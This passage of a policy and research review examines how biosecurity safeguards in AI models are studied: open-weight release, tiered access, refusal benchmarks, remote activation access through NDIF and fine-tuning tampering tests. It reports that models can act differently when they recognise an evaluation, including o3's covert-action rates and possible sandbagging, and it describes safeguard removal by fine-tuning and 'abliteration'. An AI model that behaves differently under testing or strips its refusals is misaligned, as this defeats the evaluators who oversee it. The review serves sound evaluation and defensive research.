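where D is the yearly deaths that release causes, R is the lives saved by the research that open weights make possible, s is the share of that research benefit which company access could supply instead, and A is the lives saved through public awareness, minus any harm from faster AI development. Greenblatt does not use a formula, but this one follows his reasoning. With no substitute, s is 0 and all of R counts in favour of release. If company access could supply nine-tenths of the benefit, R would have to be ten times as large to justify the same number of deaths. With a perfect substitute, only A would be left to set against them. A commenter on the post thinks R is small already, since few safety researchers had used the largest open models.

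In Greenblatt's argument, R consists of lives saved from an AI takeover. The argument does not claim that open weights help biosecurity researchers enough to justify the deaths. To justify a release on biosecurity grounds alone, research on the released models would have to prevent more biological deaths than the release caused. This is hard because a better safeguard developed afterwards does not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

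The argument also applies only to models that can significantly help amateurs. For weaker models D is close to zero, so even a modest research benefit would justify release. Precautions could also reduce D for stronger models. Greenblatt guesses that removing dangerous virology data from training, or robustly unlearning it, might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it at this level of capability. He expects open release to do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

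### Proposals for tiered release

If the need for public weights depends on a model's abilities, a single rule for all models makes little sense. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in several jurisdictions, rejects the choice between "open" and "closed" and finds large differences in safety practice among developers.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) object that each developer decides alone whether to release a model. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target because each release raises the level of danger already in circulation, making the next model look acceptable by comparison. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and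 Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models and suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. CFG separately proposes that AI safety and security institutes lead the work on risk thresholds.

Toh and Jain set out a more detailed scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, dated September 2026. They would sort models into three tiers:

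| Tier | Intended use | Weights | Conditions for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Education and training | Public | Anonymous use acceptable |
| 2 | Research and development, including safety research | Public or gated, depending on capability | Registration, identity checks and usage terms that tighten with capability |
| 3 | Work that needs frontier models | Not public | Vetted organisations only, with full logging |

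A regulator or independent body would assign each model a tier on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its intended use and safety record. The model's overall tier would be the highest of the four. A system built for biological design could therefore be placed in a high tier even if its general abilities were modest.

Toh and Jain put safety research in Tier 2, where models are less capable than those at the frontier. They also require structured access for auditors and red-teamers in both upper tiers. Someone testing a Tier 3 model's refusals would probably qualify, but a researcher who wants to invent an unlearning method and try it on that model is neither an auditor nor a red-teamer in the usual sense, and might have to qualify as part of a vetted organisation.

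The safety score raises another problem. Toh and Jain would give the narrowest access to models whose safeguards have been shown to be removable. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, the rule, read literally, would put every well-studied model under the narrowest access. To avoid this, a regulator would have to decide how much tamper resistance is enough. Someone would also have to measure tamper resistance before release, which again requires deep access to private weights.

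### Where the parties disagree

The proposals all assume that somebody can study the restricted models properly. Supporters and critics of structured access disagree partly about whether this is technically possible. They cannot settle the question in general, because a remote service might be good enough for refusal research but too limited for work on unlearning.

People who agree on what kinds of research access are possible can still disagree about what companies actually offer, and Greenblatt's conclusion about open weights depends on what they offer. Someone who expects good access services soon may be willing to restrict public weights now, but skeptics will want to see the services working first.

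Researchers' **independence** would remain in dispute even if the service were excellent, because the company that hosts the model can refuse a project, change the model or end access. The signatories of the July letter object to leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". The outside bodies that Shevlane, Seger and colleagues, and Toh and Jain propose could meet that objection only if they had the power to overrule the providers.

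The parties also differ on how much risk each arrangement leaves. Greenblatt offers a rough guess, Amodei wants tests to provide the answer, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models. Structured access also carries some risk of theft and misuse, and it cannot undo past releases. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models modified to remove their refusals.

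## Refusal research with ordinary queries and helpful-only models

Research on refusals requires less from a remote service than any other safeguard research, because refusals appear in the model's output. In 2026, several teams counted refusals of biological questions and learned a good deal, but they often could not explain their results without a helpful-only model or a way to switch off the provider's classifiers.

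### Counting refusals from outside

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts in *BioTIER* by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts form three sets:

- 249 prompts concern catastrophic harm, and a model should refuse them for everyone.
- 149 prompts concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. A model should refuse them for the public but may answer them for verified researchers.
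- 144 prompts concern ordinary biology, or harmless questions close to a risky topic. A model should always answer them.

SecureBio's team sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, while general background counted as a refusal. The table shows how often some of the models refused the 398 prompts in the first two sets. The team retested four of them on 2 July 2026.

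| Model | Refused, first run | Refused, July re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (highest open-weight model) | 47.1% | not repeated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (lowest of all) | 5.6% | not repeated |

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistaken refusals clustered on questions close to a risky topic. The team also found one hazardous theme, which it does not name, on which most models answered every prompt. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. A developer could act on this finding, and the team needed only ordinary access to make it.

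The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the scores measure how closely a system follows one policy, written for general users. A service for verified scientists that appropriately answered the 149 research prompts would lose more than a third of its marks. The scores also do not measure whether an answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, but some of those answers may have been useless.

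The re-runs show that outsiders can learn little about why refusal behavior changes. None of Gemini's refusals in the first run came from a block at Google's interface, but almost all of those in July did, so the improvement came from a filter. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive within weeks, and outsiders cannot tell from refusal counts alone what the providers had changed.

A model can also have a high refusal rate without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The wording stays nearly constant, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a more dangerous source. Each model's score is Youden's J, calculated here as the refusal rate on the most dangerous version minus the refusal rate on the harmless one. A perfect score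 is 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score of the 19 models, 0.787, because it refused 81.7% of the most dangerous versions and only 3.0% of the harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, 94.6%, but scored only 0.038 because it refused the harmless versions almost as often as the most dangerous ones.

In BioTIER, the same Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different hosting companies. Weidener and colleagues also placed a short instruction before each prompt. Because Kimi K2.6 is open-weight, a researcher could download it and run both sets of prompts on one machine to find the reason for the difference. Nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can do that.

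For this reason, Weidener and colleagues are careful about explaining why Anthropic's models refused far more than most others. They attribute the difference to the whole route by which a user reaches the model, not to its weights. They base this on the fact that 99.8% of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals received the same label, "safety policy", which suggests that the refusals were a few standard messages. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a panel of judge models assigned the labels and "safety policy" is broad enough to fit a refusal that the model had reasoned out for itself.

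### Too few decisions left to study

Wintermute and colleagues tested whether an AI agent can spot a hazard by reasoning about biological data. In their 46 fictional tasks, the wording of the request looks ordinary, and the danger appears only when the agent examines an attached file. Each of the 16 combinations of model and agent software attempted all 107 tasks three times, for a total of 5,136 runs.

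Total refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine research tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often, and the two rates were strongly correlated across combinations (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary of a request triggers most refusals. The routine tasks contained more alarming words, which a provider's filter could react to before the agent looked at any data.

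The filters therefore removed much of the evidence that the study was meant to collect. When the agents had to judge a task instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden-hazard tasks, compared with 13% before. One combination made 46 × 3 = 138 attempts at those tasks, so the increase is from about 18 correct refusals to between 20 and 27. Wintermute and colleagues call the result preliminary and want a larger set of unblocked runs. Sending more prompts through the same interface would be inefficient, because the filters would block many of those too. The providers could instead switch off the filters for the study.

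Researchers who send hazardous prompts through an ordinary account also risk being flagged for misuse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors that flag risky biological activity, followed by automated and sometimes human review. The company may suspend accounts for misuse and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Running BioTIER's hazardous prompts ten times each means sending 3,980 requests to one model, which could look much like misuse if the researcher has no agreement with the provider.

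### The same prompts to three versions

The comparison used to trace one declined question about caterpillars can also measure how much each safeguard withholds. The researcher sends the same large set of prompts to the helpful-only model, the refusing model with the classifiers off, and the refusing model with the classifiers on. Experts grade the answers for accuracy, because counting refusals cannot distinguish a good answer from a confident mistake. The figures below, which are invented, show the number of correct answers two imaginary systems gave to 100 hazardous prompts.

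| Version tested (invented figures) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 80 | 10 |
| Refusing model, classifiers off | 20 | 8 |
| Refusing model, classifiers on | 4 | 4 |

The two systems differ in how much their safeguards withhold, although they look equally safe to an ordinary user, who gets four correct answers from each. System A could give 80 correct answers, but its refusal training withholds 60 and its classifiers block 16 of the other 20. System B could give only ten, and its safeguards withhold six. Someone who got past all the safeguards would therefore gain 76 more correct answers from System A and six more from System B.

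The three versions give h, r and d correct answers, in the order of the table. Refusal training withholds a share (h − r)/h of the correct answers the model can give, and the classifiers stop a share (r − d)/r of the rest. For System A, the shares are 75% and 80%. The second share measures the classifiers only on prompts that the model failed to refuse. To measure the classifiers alone, the researcher needs a fourth version, the helpful-only model with the classifiers on. If the classifiers still stopped 80% of System A's correct answers, 16 would get through. If 40 got through, the classifiers would be much weaker on the prompts that refusal training normally handles, and an attacker who defeated the refusal training would face less protection than the three-version test implied.

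The experiment should also include harmless prompts, since they show which safeguard is obstructing legitimate work. The provider has to keep every version fixed until the runs are finished and give each one the same tools and opening instructions. When Weidener and colleagues tried four opening instructions on five models, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three. Giving a helpful-only model its own opening instructions could therefore produce a large difference in refusal rates that has nothing to do with refusal training.

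The closest practice to this comes from SecureBio, which assesses unreleased models for developers. Under its published principles, it tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, including safeguards. It also requests versions "without safety filters or safety fine-tuning" and discloses in its reports which versions it had. Developers may not grant these requests, and SecureBio promises to say publicly when its access was too limited.

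Other groups want results that distinguish between these versions. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards and the performance of people who use AI, because each supports different conclusions. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting safeguards separately for each form in which a company offers a model, along with the model's performance after someone bypasses them.

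Public weights are only a partial alternative here, because they come without a commercial provider's classifiers. For a closed system, the provider has to supply all the versions. This should be one of the easier kinds of structured access to offer, because researchers can use every version through an ordinary interface without seeing the model's internals.

### Measuring help with the safeguards off

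A model that refuses requests is poorly suited to research on what it could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of three biosecurity tasks for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at one task. The refusals were the result of good safeguards, but they leave the models' ability at the task unknown.

Anthropic avoided the problem in several controlled trials by removing Claude's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made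 substantially fewer critical errors.

The difference between the groups is the model's "uplift". The text of Anthropic's account gives neither the number of participants nor a ratio between the scores, so readers cannot easily judge how precise the estimate is. Anthropic ran the trials on its own product, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of many such evaluations are very opaque. Anthropic calls written plans an imperfect proxy, because a real attempt also depends on materials, persistence and practical skill. In a separate laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight participants and basic protocols, the company found no evidence of uplift, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

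As Anthropic describes them, the planning trials also had no group that used Claude with its safeguards on, so they estimate how much an unprotected model helps but not how much of that help the safeguards prevent. A third group using the safeguarded model would provide the missing comparison, as the second and third versions do in the paired design.

Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and university researchers, took the opposite approach and gave novices several frontier models with the safeguards in place. The participants worked on ten tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, and outperformed a group that had only internet search on nearly all of them. Nearly 90% reported no meaningful barrier to getting the information. Ordinary access was therefore enough to show that the deployed models helped novices, which is arguably the more urgent finding. But the result depends on the safeguards in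 place at the time. If a provider tightens its filter, the measured uplift may fall even though the model's knowledge is unchanged. Anthropic's design is less exposed to this problem because it had no filter to change.

### Access for biologists and access for testers

OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it was developing rules to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" for biology. The programme it later described, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower than the helpful-only access this phrase suggests. As of July 2026, it was open to select institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications. The system still blocks answers associated with weaponisation,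 and OpenAI still applies its usage policies and monitors for abuse.

Such a service helps a virologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering refusals. It is of limited use for testing safeguards, because the prompts that matter most remain blocked and the customer cannot switch off one layer at a time. A tester could compare it with the public service to see which dual-use answers the public service's extra restrictions withhold, but could not tell whether a filter or the model was responsible. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 has the same drawback.

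Under BioTIER's recommendations, verified scientists with institutional oversight would get answers to the 149 research prompts. They would not get answers to the 249 prompts on catastrophic harm, with an exception for biosecurity researchers who need to check what a model can still do after its developer has tried to remove the knowledge. Those researchers would need additional vetting. SecureBio already restricts access to the test itself in a similar way. Developers and verified biosecurity researchers have to request it, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

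Credentials designed for biologists may not suit researchers who study refusals. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories and asking users to verify who they are before releasing them. Moderate-risk biology might need an identity check, at under two dollars per user, and high-risk biology a biosafety certificate. He estimates that even a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The scheme looks practical for laboratory scientists, but a computer scientist may have no biosafety certificate, and a certificate for handling pathogens is little evidence that its holder should have a model that answers everything. SecureBio's team adds that institutions might share credentials and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

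GovAI recommends that developers who relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers add other oversight to compensate. For safeguard testing, this could mean fixed prompt sets, complete logs and a limited period of access. A refusal experiment can accommodate all three, though a fixed prompt set would be useless to a drug-discovery group.

Far fewer groups get access to actual helpful-only models. Anthropic refers to "trusted parties" in limited cases such as its planning trials. SecureBio asks for unprotected versions when it assesses a model before release, as it has done for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and government institutes also use helpful-only models. These are arrangements with particular organisations for particular assessments. Neither OpenAI's programme page nor Anthropic's account of its trials describes a way for a university group to apply for a helpful-only model to run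 an experiment of its own design. This is a gap in what companies offer, since the experiment itself needs only prompts and answers.

### Questions that answers cannot settle

Even all four versions would not show how the model comes to refuse. Two models can withhold the same 60 answers, one because it recognises the hazard and the other because it reacts to a few words. None of the existing biosecurity benchmarks that *BioRefusalAudit* reviews distinguishes the first, deep kind of refusal from the second, shallow kind.

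A refusal rate also does not measure how durable the refusals are. System A's training might block access to three-quarters of its knowledge today but almost none after a short fine-tuning run. This weakness may matter little for a closed model without a fine-tuning service, unless someone steals the weights, but it could matter more than any figure in the table if the developer plans to publish them.

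The helpful-only model may also differ from the deployed one in more than its willingness to answer. A developer might make it from a snapshot taken before refusal training, so that it lacks the deployed model's later training. Or the developer might train the refusals away afterwards, which could damage other abilities. Either way, part of the gap between h and r would reflect a difference in skill. Researchers can check for this with difficult but harmless biology questions that both models answer. If the scores match, the comparison is probably sound, at least for knowledge of that kind. If the helpful-only model does worse, its score on hazardous prompts probably understates what the deployed model knows, and the developer would have to explain how it made the helpful-only model before anyone could correct the estimate.

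## Refusals and hidden knowledge studied through remote activation access

A model's activations may show why it refuses a request when its answers do not. But researchers usually have to run a model themselves to read its activations, and most university groups lack the hardware to run a large one. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change the activations over the internet for free. Northeastern University developed it with the Delta supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

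### From a laptop to a shared model

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how remote activation access works. The researcher writes an experiment in Python with the NNsight library. The researcher's laptop holds only the names of the model's layers and the shapes of the arrays that pass through them, not the weights. The code refers to the values in those arrays as if they already existed. For example, it can take a layer's output, set three of its values to 10 and keep the final scores. At this stage, NNsight records these operations without running them.

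The record is an intervention graph, a map of the operations and the values that flow between them. Links called getters carry values from the model into the experiment, and links called setters put values back. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot change an early layer using a later value that depends on it. To do that, a researcher has to run the model twice and carry the value from the first run into the second.

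NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. The server runs the model as usual and performs the researcher's operations at the points the graph specifies. If the model is too large for one processor (GPU), each GPU holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph. The server then returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. The model is unchanged, and the next researcher uses the same copy.

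In one of the paper's examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". The experiment also runs the same sentence about the Colosseum, copies the activation for "Colosseum" at one layer, and pastes it over the activation for "Louvre". The model then predicts "Rome". This technique, activation patching, shows that information about the location passes through that point in the network.

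### Small models and slow loading

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because researchers who study the insides of models mostly study weak ones. They took 184 papers from the references of a survey of interpretability research and recorded the largest model in each and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available. In 2019 and 2020, the median published model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

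They suggest that engineering and hardware are partly to blame. That is plausible, but the survey counted models and did not collect researchers' reasons for choosing them, and some may choose a small model because it is easier to analyze. The gap matters for biosecurity whatever the cause. A model that scores barely above chance has little virology knowledge to withhold, so its refusals may be a poor guide to those of a model with much more.

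To test the speed of the service, the team ran activation patching on 32 short sentences with models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters, both on their own computing node and through NDIF. On the node, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF keeps its models loaded, so this wait nearly disappeared, though communication added a roughly constant delay. For models of three billion parameters or more, NDIF was faster.

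NDIF's inventors also compared it with Petals, which spreads a model's layers over many contributors' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at interventions because Petals has to send activations to the researcher's machine and back. The inventors ran these tests themselves, and they acknowledge that Petals was built mainly for ordinary prediction.

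### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes a trial of the same software at a small institution, Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Sixteen researchers in seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used the service between 12 May and 25 June 2025.

The three main models would have filled the server's eight GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 needed five and an 8-billion-parameter version needed two. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, needed one to itself because the software could not put two models on one GPU. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, would not have fitted, because it needs 810 GB at two bytes per weight and the whole server had 384 GB.

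Use grew from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some runs crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs. Downloading activations could take 30 minutes. Users gave onboarding and ease of use 4.2 out of 5, and about half estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, possibly as few as six, since the 83.3% who reported building the service partly into their research would fit five people out of six.

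Some of the complaints matter for safeguard research. Users wanted to switch between models within a session, as a researcher would when comparing a model before and after unlearning. They also wanted built-in support for remote dictionary learning, the method for training sparse autoencoders such as those in *BioRefusalAudit*. Without it, a team repeating that analysis on a larger model might have to download the activations and train the autoencoder elsewhere.

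### How much data has to travel

The slow downloads are unsurprising given the size of the data. Suppose a researcher wants the activations from every layer for 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each. The model has 126 layers of width 16,384, the dimensions of the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the server stores each value in two bytes. The total is

1,000 × 200 × 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 826 GB.

Most researchers want the activations only as a means to another result, such as a trained probe (a small classifier). A simple probe for one layer has 16,384 weights and an offset. The server can train the probes itself by running the prompts in small batches, adjusting the probes after each batch and then discarding the activations. The table shows what the researcher would have to download in each case. The times assume 60 MB per second, the network speed in the comparison with Petals.

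| What the server returns | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token at every layer | 826 GB | 3.8 hours |
| Activations for the last token of each prompt, at every layer | 4.1 GB | 69 seconds |
| 126 trained probes, one per layer | 4.1 MB | Under a tenth of a second |
| The accuracy of each probe | About 250 bytes | Negligible |

To get this saving, the researcher has to decide beforehand what to compute. A researcher with the raw activations on disk can look through them for unexpected patterns, but one with only 126 accuracy scores needs another run for every new idea. Extra runs are little trouble while the same model remains available, but needing them makes open-ended exploration more awkward than testing a definite hypothesis.

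### Experiments on refusals

The demonstrations in the NDIF paper are about cities and sentence grammar, but the methods would suit several questions about safeguards. One is where in the network a refusal takes shape. The researcher collects prompts that the model declines and closely matched prompts that it answers, and fits a probe at each layer. The probe calculates

p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers that training sets, and σ is a function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the model will refuse. If the probes do no better than chance up to the twentieth layer and predict refusals well from the thirtieth, the information that decides the matter probably becomes readable somewhere in between.

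Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the vocabulary of a request triggers most refusals, so such a probe might look accurate while detecting only alarming words. The researcher therefore needs test prompts whose wording suggests the wrong outcome, such as alarming-sounding questions that the model answers. The matched protein-design tasks from Weidener and colleagues would also help, because their wording hardly changes while the hazard does. If the activations that predict refusal change with the hazard, the model is probably recognising it, and if they stay the same across the versions, the model is probably reacting to the phrasing.

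Activation patching can then test whether an activation causes refusals. Suppose a researcher copies an activation from a declined prompt into the model's run on a harmless one, such as a question about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. If the model now refuses to answer, something at that layer is enough to produce a refusal. Changing the activations there during a declined prompt tests whether the refusal depends on that layer. This also gives a first estimate of tamper resistance, because if a slight, temporary change stops the refusals, a lasting change to the weights probably could too.

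A study of refusals needs the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. The NDIF paper's code examples mostly load the pretrained versions, which have had no refusal training but could serve as a comparison. NDIF has no commercial classifier to interfere with such a study, so researchers also cannot use the service to study one.

### Reading knowledge after unlearning

A model that gives wrong answers after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or just stopped using it. A probe can help determine which. The researcher takes questions from the removed subject, pairs each with a right and a wrong answer, and records the model's activations as it reads each question with each answer. The researcher then trains the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on some of the questions and tests it on the rest. The subject can be a harmless stand-in, so the experiment needs no hazardous material.

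In an invented example, the probe is right 85% of the time on the original model and 70% on the unlearned one, where guessing would give 50%. The 70% could mean that much of the knowledge survived, but the probe might instead have learned that right answers are longer or more precisely worded. Testing on a model that never saw the subject can separate these explanations. If the probe scores 52% there, the 70% reflects knowledge that remains in the unlearned model. If it scores 68%, nearly all of the apparent knowledge came from clues in the wording.

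A low score is harder to interpret. The model may encode the knowledge in a form that a simple probe cannot read, or the weights may still hold knowledge that the prompts used do not bring out. A low score is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent if the researcher has tried several kinds of probe. Researchers usually then train the model a little to see whether the knowledge returns.

### Gradients, adapters and the choice of models

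Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for computing gradients remotely, which lets a researcher estimate the effect of many activations at once instead of patching them one by one. They also show how to train a probe or an adapter on the server. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. In their toy example, they attach an adapter to the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B and train it to answer a blank prompt with "Paris". The example uses a session, which sends several runs as one request so that later runs can use earlier results without a download.

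The current overview of nnsight (version 0.8.4) lists gradients, sessions, remote runs and a function for persistent edits, but it does not specify whether persistent edits work on NDIF. In the system described in the 2024 paper, users can simulate a change to the shared model without permanently altering it. Remote users can therefore do light training around a frozen model, but a researcher who wants to fine-tune all the weights and keep the result needs another kind of service.

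NDIF's *Get Started* mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also mentions gpt-oss-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, and offers to load other models on demand, including checkpoints, which are snapshots from different stages of training. Safeguard researchers could use checkpoints to study a model as it acquires its refusals, if the developer has published them. The named models are old by the standards of 2026, so researchers who want to study current safeguards would depend on the on-demand option.

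It is less clear who may use the service. According to *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for the independent probing library lmprobe, NDIF admits only users based in the United States. NDIF's introduction describes the models as "open for public use" and mentions no such restriction. If the restriction still applies, European researchers would need a service like eDIF, whose server is far smaller.

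### Replacing the hardware

All the models NDIF is known to host are open-weight, so anyone with enough GPUs could download them and run the same experiments. NDIF saves researchers the cost of the machines, but it still depends on developers publishing weights. If they stopped, NDIF would have no new models to host unless they agreed to lend it private ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation. They say companies could technically adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage them to do so.

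*NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents hosted access as a middle way between closed and open models. It argues that closed models concentrate power and knowledge in a few companies and that open models leave nobody accountable for the damage they do. With NNsight, researchers could alter the workings of a large model "without taking custody" of it. Shevlane predicted a similar arrangement in 2022, in which researchers would upload analysis tools to a developer's model.

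NDIF is good evidence that such an arrangement can support serious interpretability research, but much weaker evidence that it can protect a secret model, because its operators have had little to keep secret. The paper says users cannot directly access the hosted parameters and work with a copy. However, the project page *NNsight and NDIF* lists model parameters among what NNsight exposes. This is harmless when the parameters are already public, but the developer of a closed model would have to remove the feature and work out what an outsider could reconstruct from the activations and gradients.

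Closed developers would have existing tools to build on. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, a system that Anthropic had built by 2021 for its own staff to inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, so users cannot safely share a model and each needs a separate copy. NNsight's graphs avoid this by restricting users to recorded operations, which makes a shared service much cheaper. They might also help a developer review an experiment before running it, since the whole request arrives as a file.

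### What closed developers share with evaluators

Companies already use activations in their own safety work, as with GPT-6 Astra's classifiers, and outside researchers cannot study such classifiers properly without seeing the same activations. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy post by Apollo Research and AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, reports that Anthropic has altered activations during its own tests. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

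Outside evaluators have had less access. Apollo reports that several frontier companies voluntarily let third parties test models before release. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo also edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which ordinary access does not allow. But in May 2026 Apollo was still asking for activations as part of a minimum standard, so evaluators evidently could not count on getting them. Four months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had found that many evaluators still had only black-box access. None of these arrangements is open to university groups in the way NDIF is.

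Apollo's argument rests on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave accordingly. o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the team removed remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Reading a model's reasoning can miss evaluation awareness, because the model may not write its suspicion down. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%, but found unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5% when it examined the activations.

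Apollo concludes from this that evaluators need access to the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer has its own way of suppressing evaluation awareness, outside evaluators should have an equivalent. More generally, outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators. Apollo expects isolated testing environments to protect the models, and leaves the technical details to the research community.

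Apollo tests models for deception and says it has worked with all the frontier laboratories, so a rule that guaranteed evaluators deeper access would help its business. The o3 figures are still hard to dismiss, because changing only the written reasoning nearly doubled the rate of misbehaviour. The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's unpublished internals, which outsiders cannot check without the access Apollo is requesting.

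Apollo is concerned with loss of control and does not discuss biological weapons, but the problem would also apply to biosecurity tests. A model that recognised such a test might refuse more often than it does in ordinary use, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. A helpful-only model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly on questions it could answer, which would make it look less knowledgeable than it is. Probes might reveal either behaviour, if evaluators could run them on the closed model.

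Apollo's parity rule would help less with research on new safeguards, because it ties access to the tests a company has already chosen to run. Under the rule, a university researcher with a new method for finding unlearned knowledge would have no claim to access the model.

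## Tampering experiments through fine-tuning services

Researchers who use NDIF share a model whose weights stay fixed, so they cannot test whether a safeguard would survive further training. That test requires a tampering experiment, in which researchers deliberately modify a safeguarded model and then measure its behavior. A fine-tuning service, which trains a model on the provider's machines using the customer's examples, seems like the obvious way to run such an experiment remotely. How well it replaces a downloaded copy depends on how much of the training the provider lets the researcher control.

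### What the experiment measures

The researcher starts with a safeguarded model and modifies it in several ways, such as fine-tuning on different data and at different strengths. At intervals during each modification, the researcher runs two tests. One measures harmful capability, for example how fully the model answers prompts it should refuse. The other measures general ability on harmless questions. The researcher then plots both scores against the training effort so far, measured in steps, examples or dollars. The second test is needed because training that removes safeguards can also damage the model's general ability, and a model that answers harmful prompts with nonsense is no use to an attacker.

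If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues think, the main result is a cost, which one can write as

T = the smallest e for which H(e) ≥ h and U(e) ≥ 0.9 × U(0)

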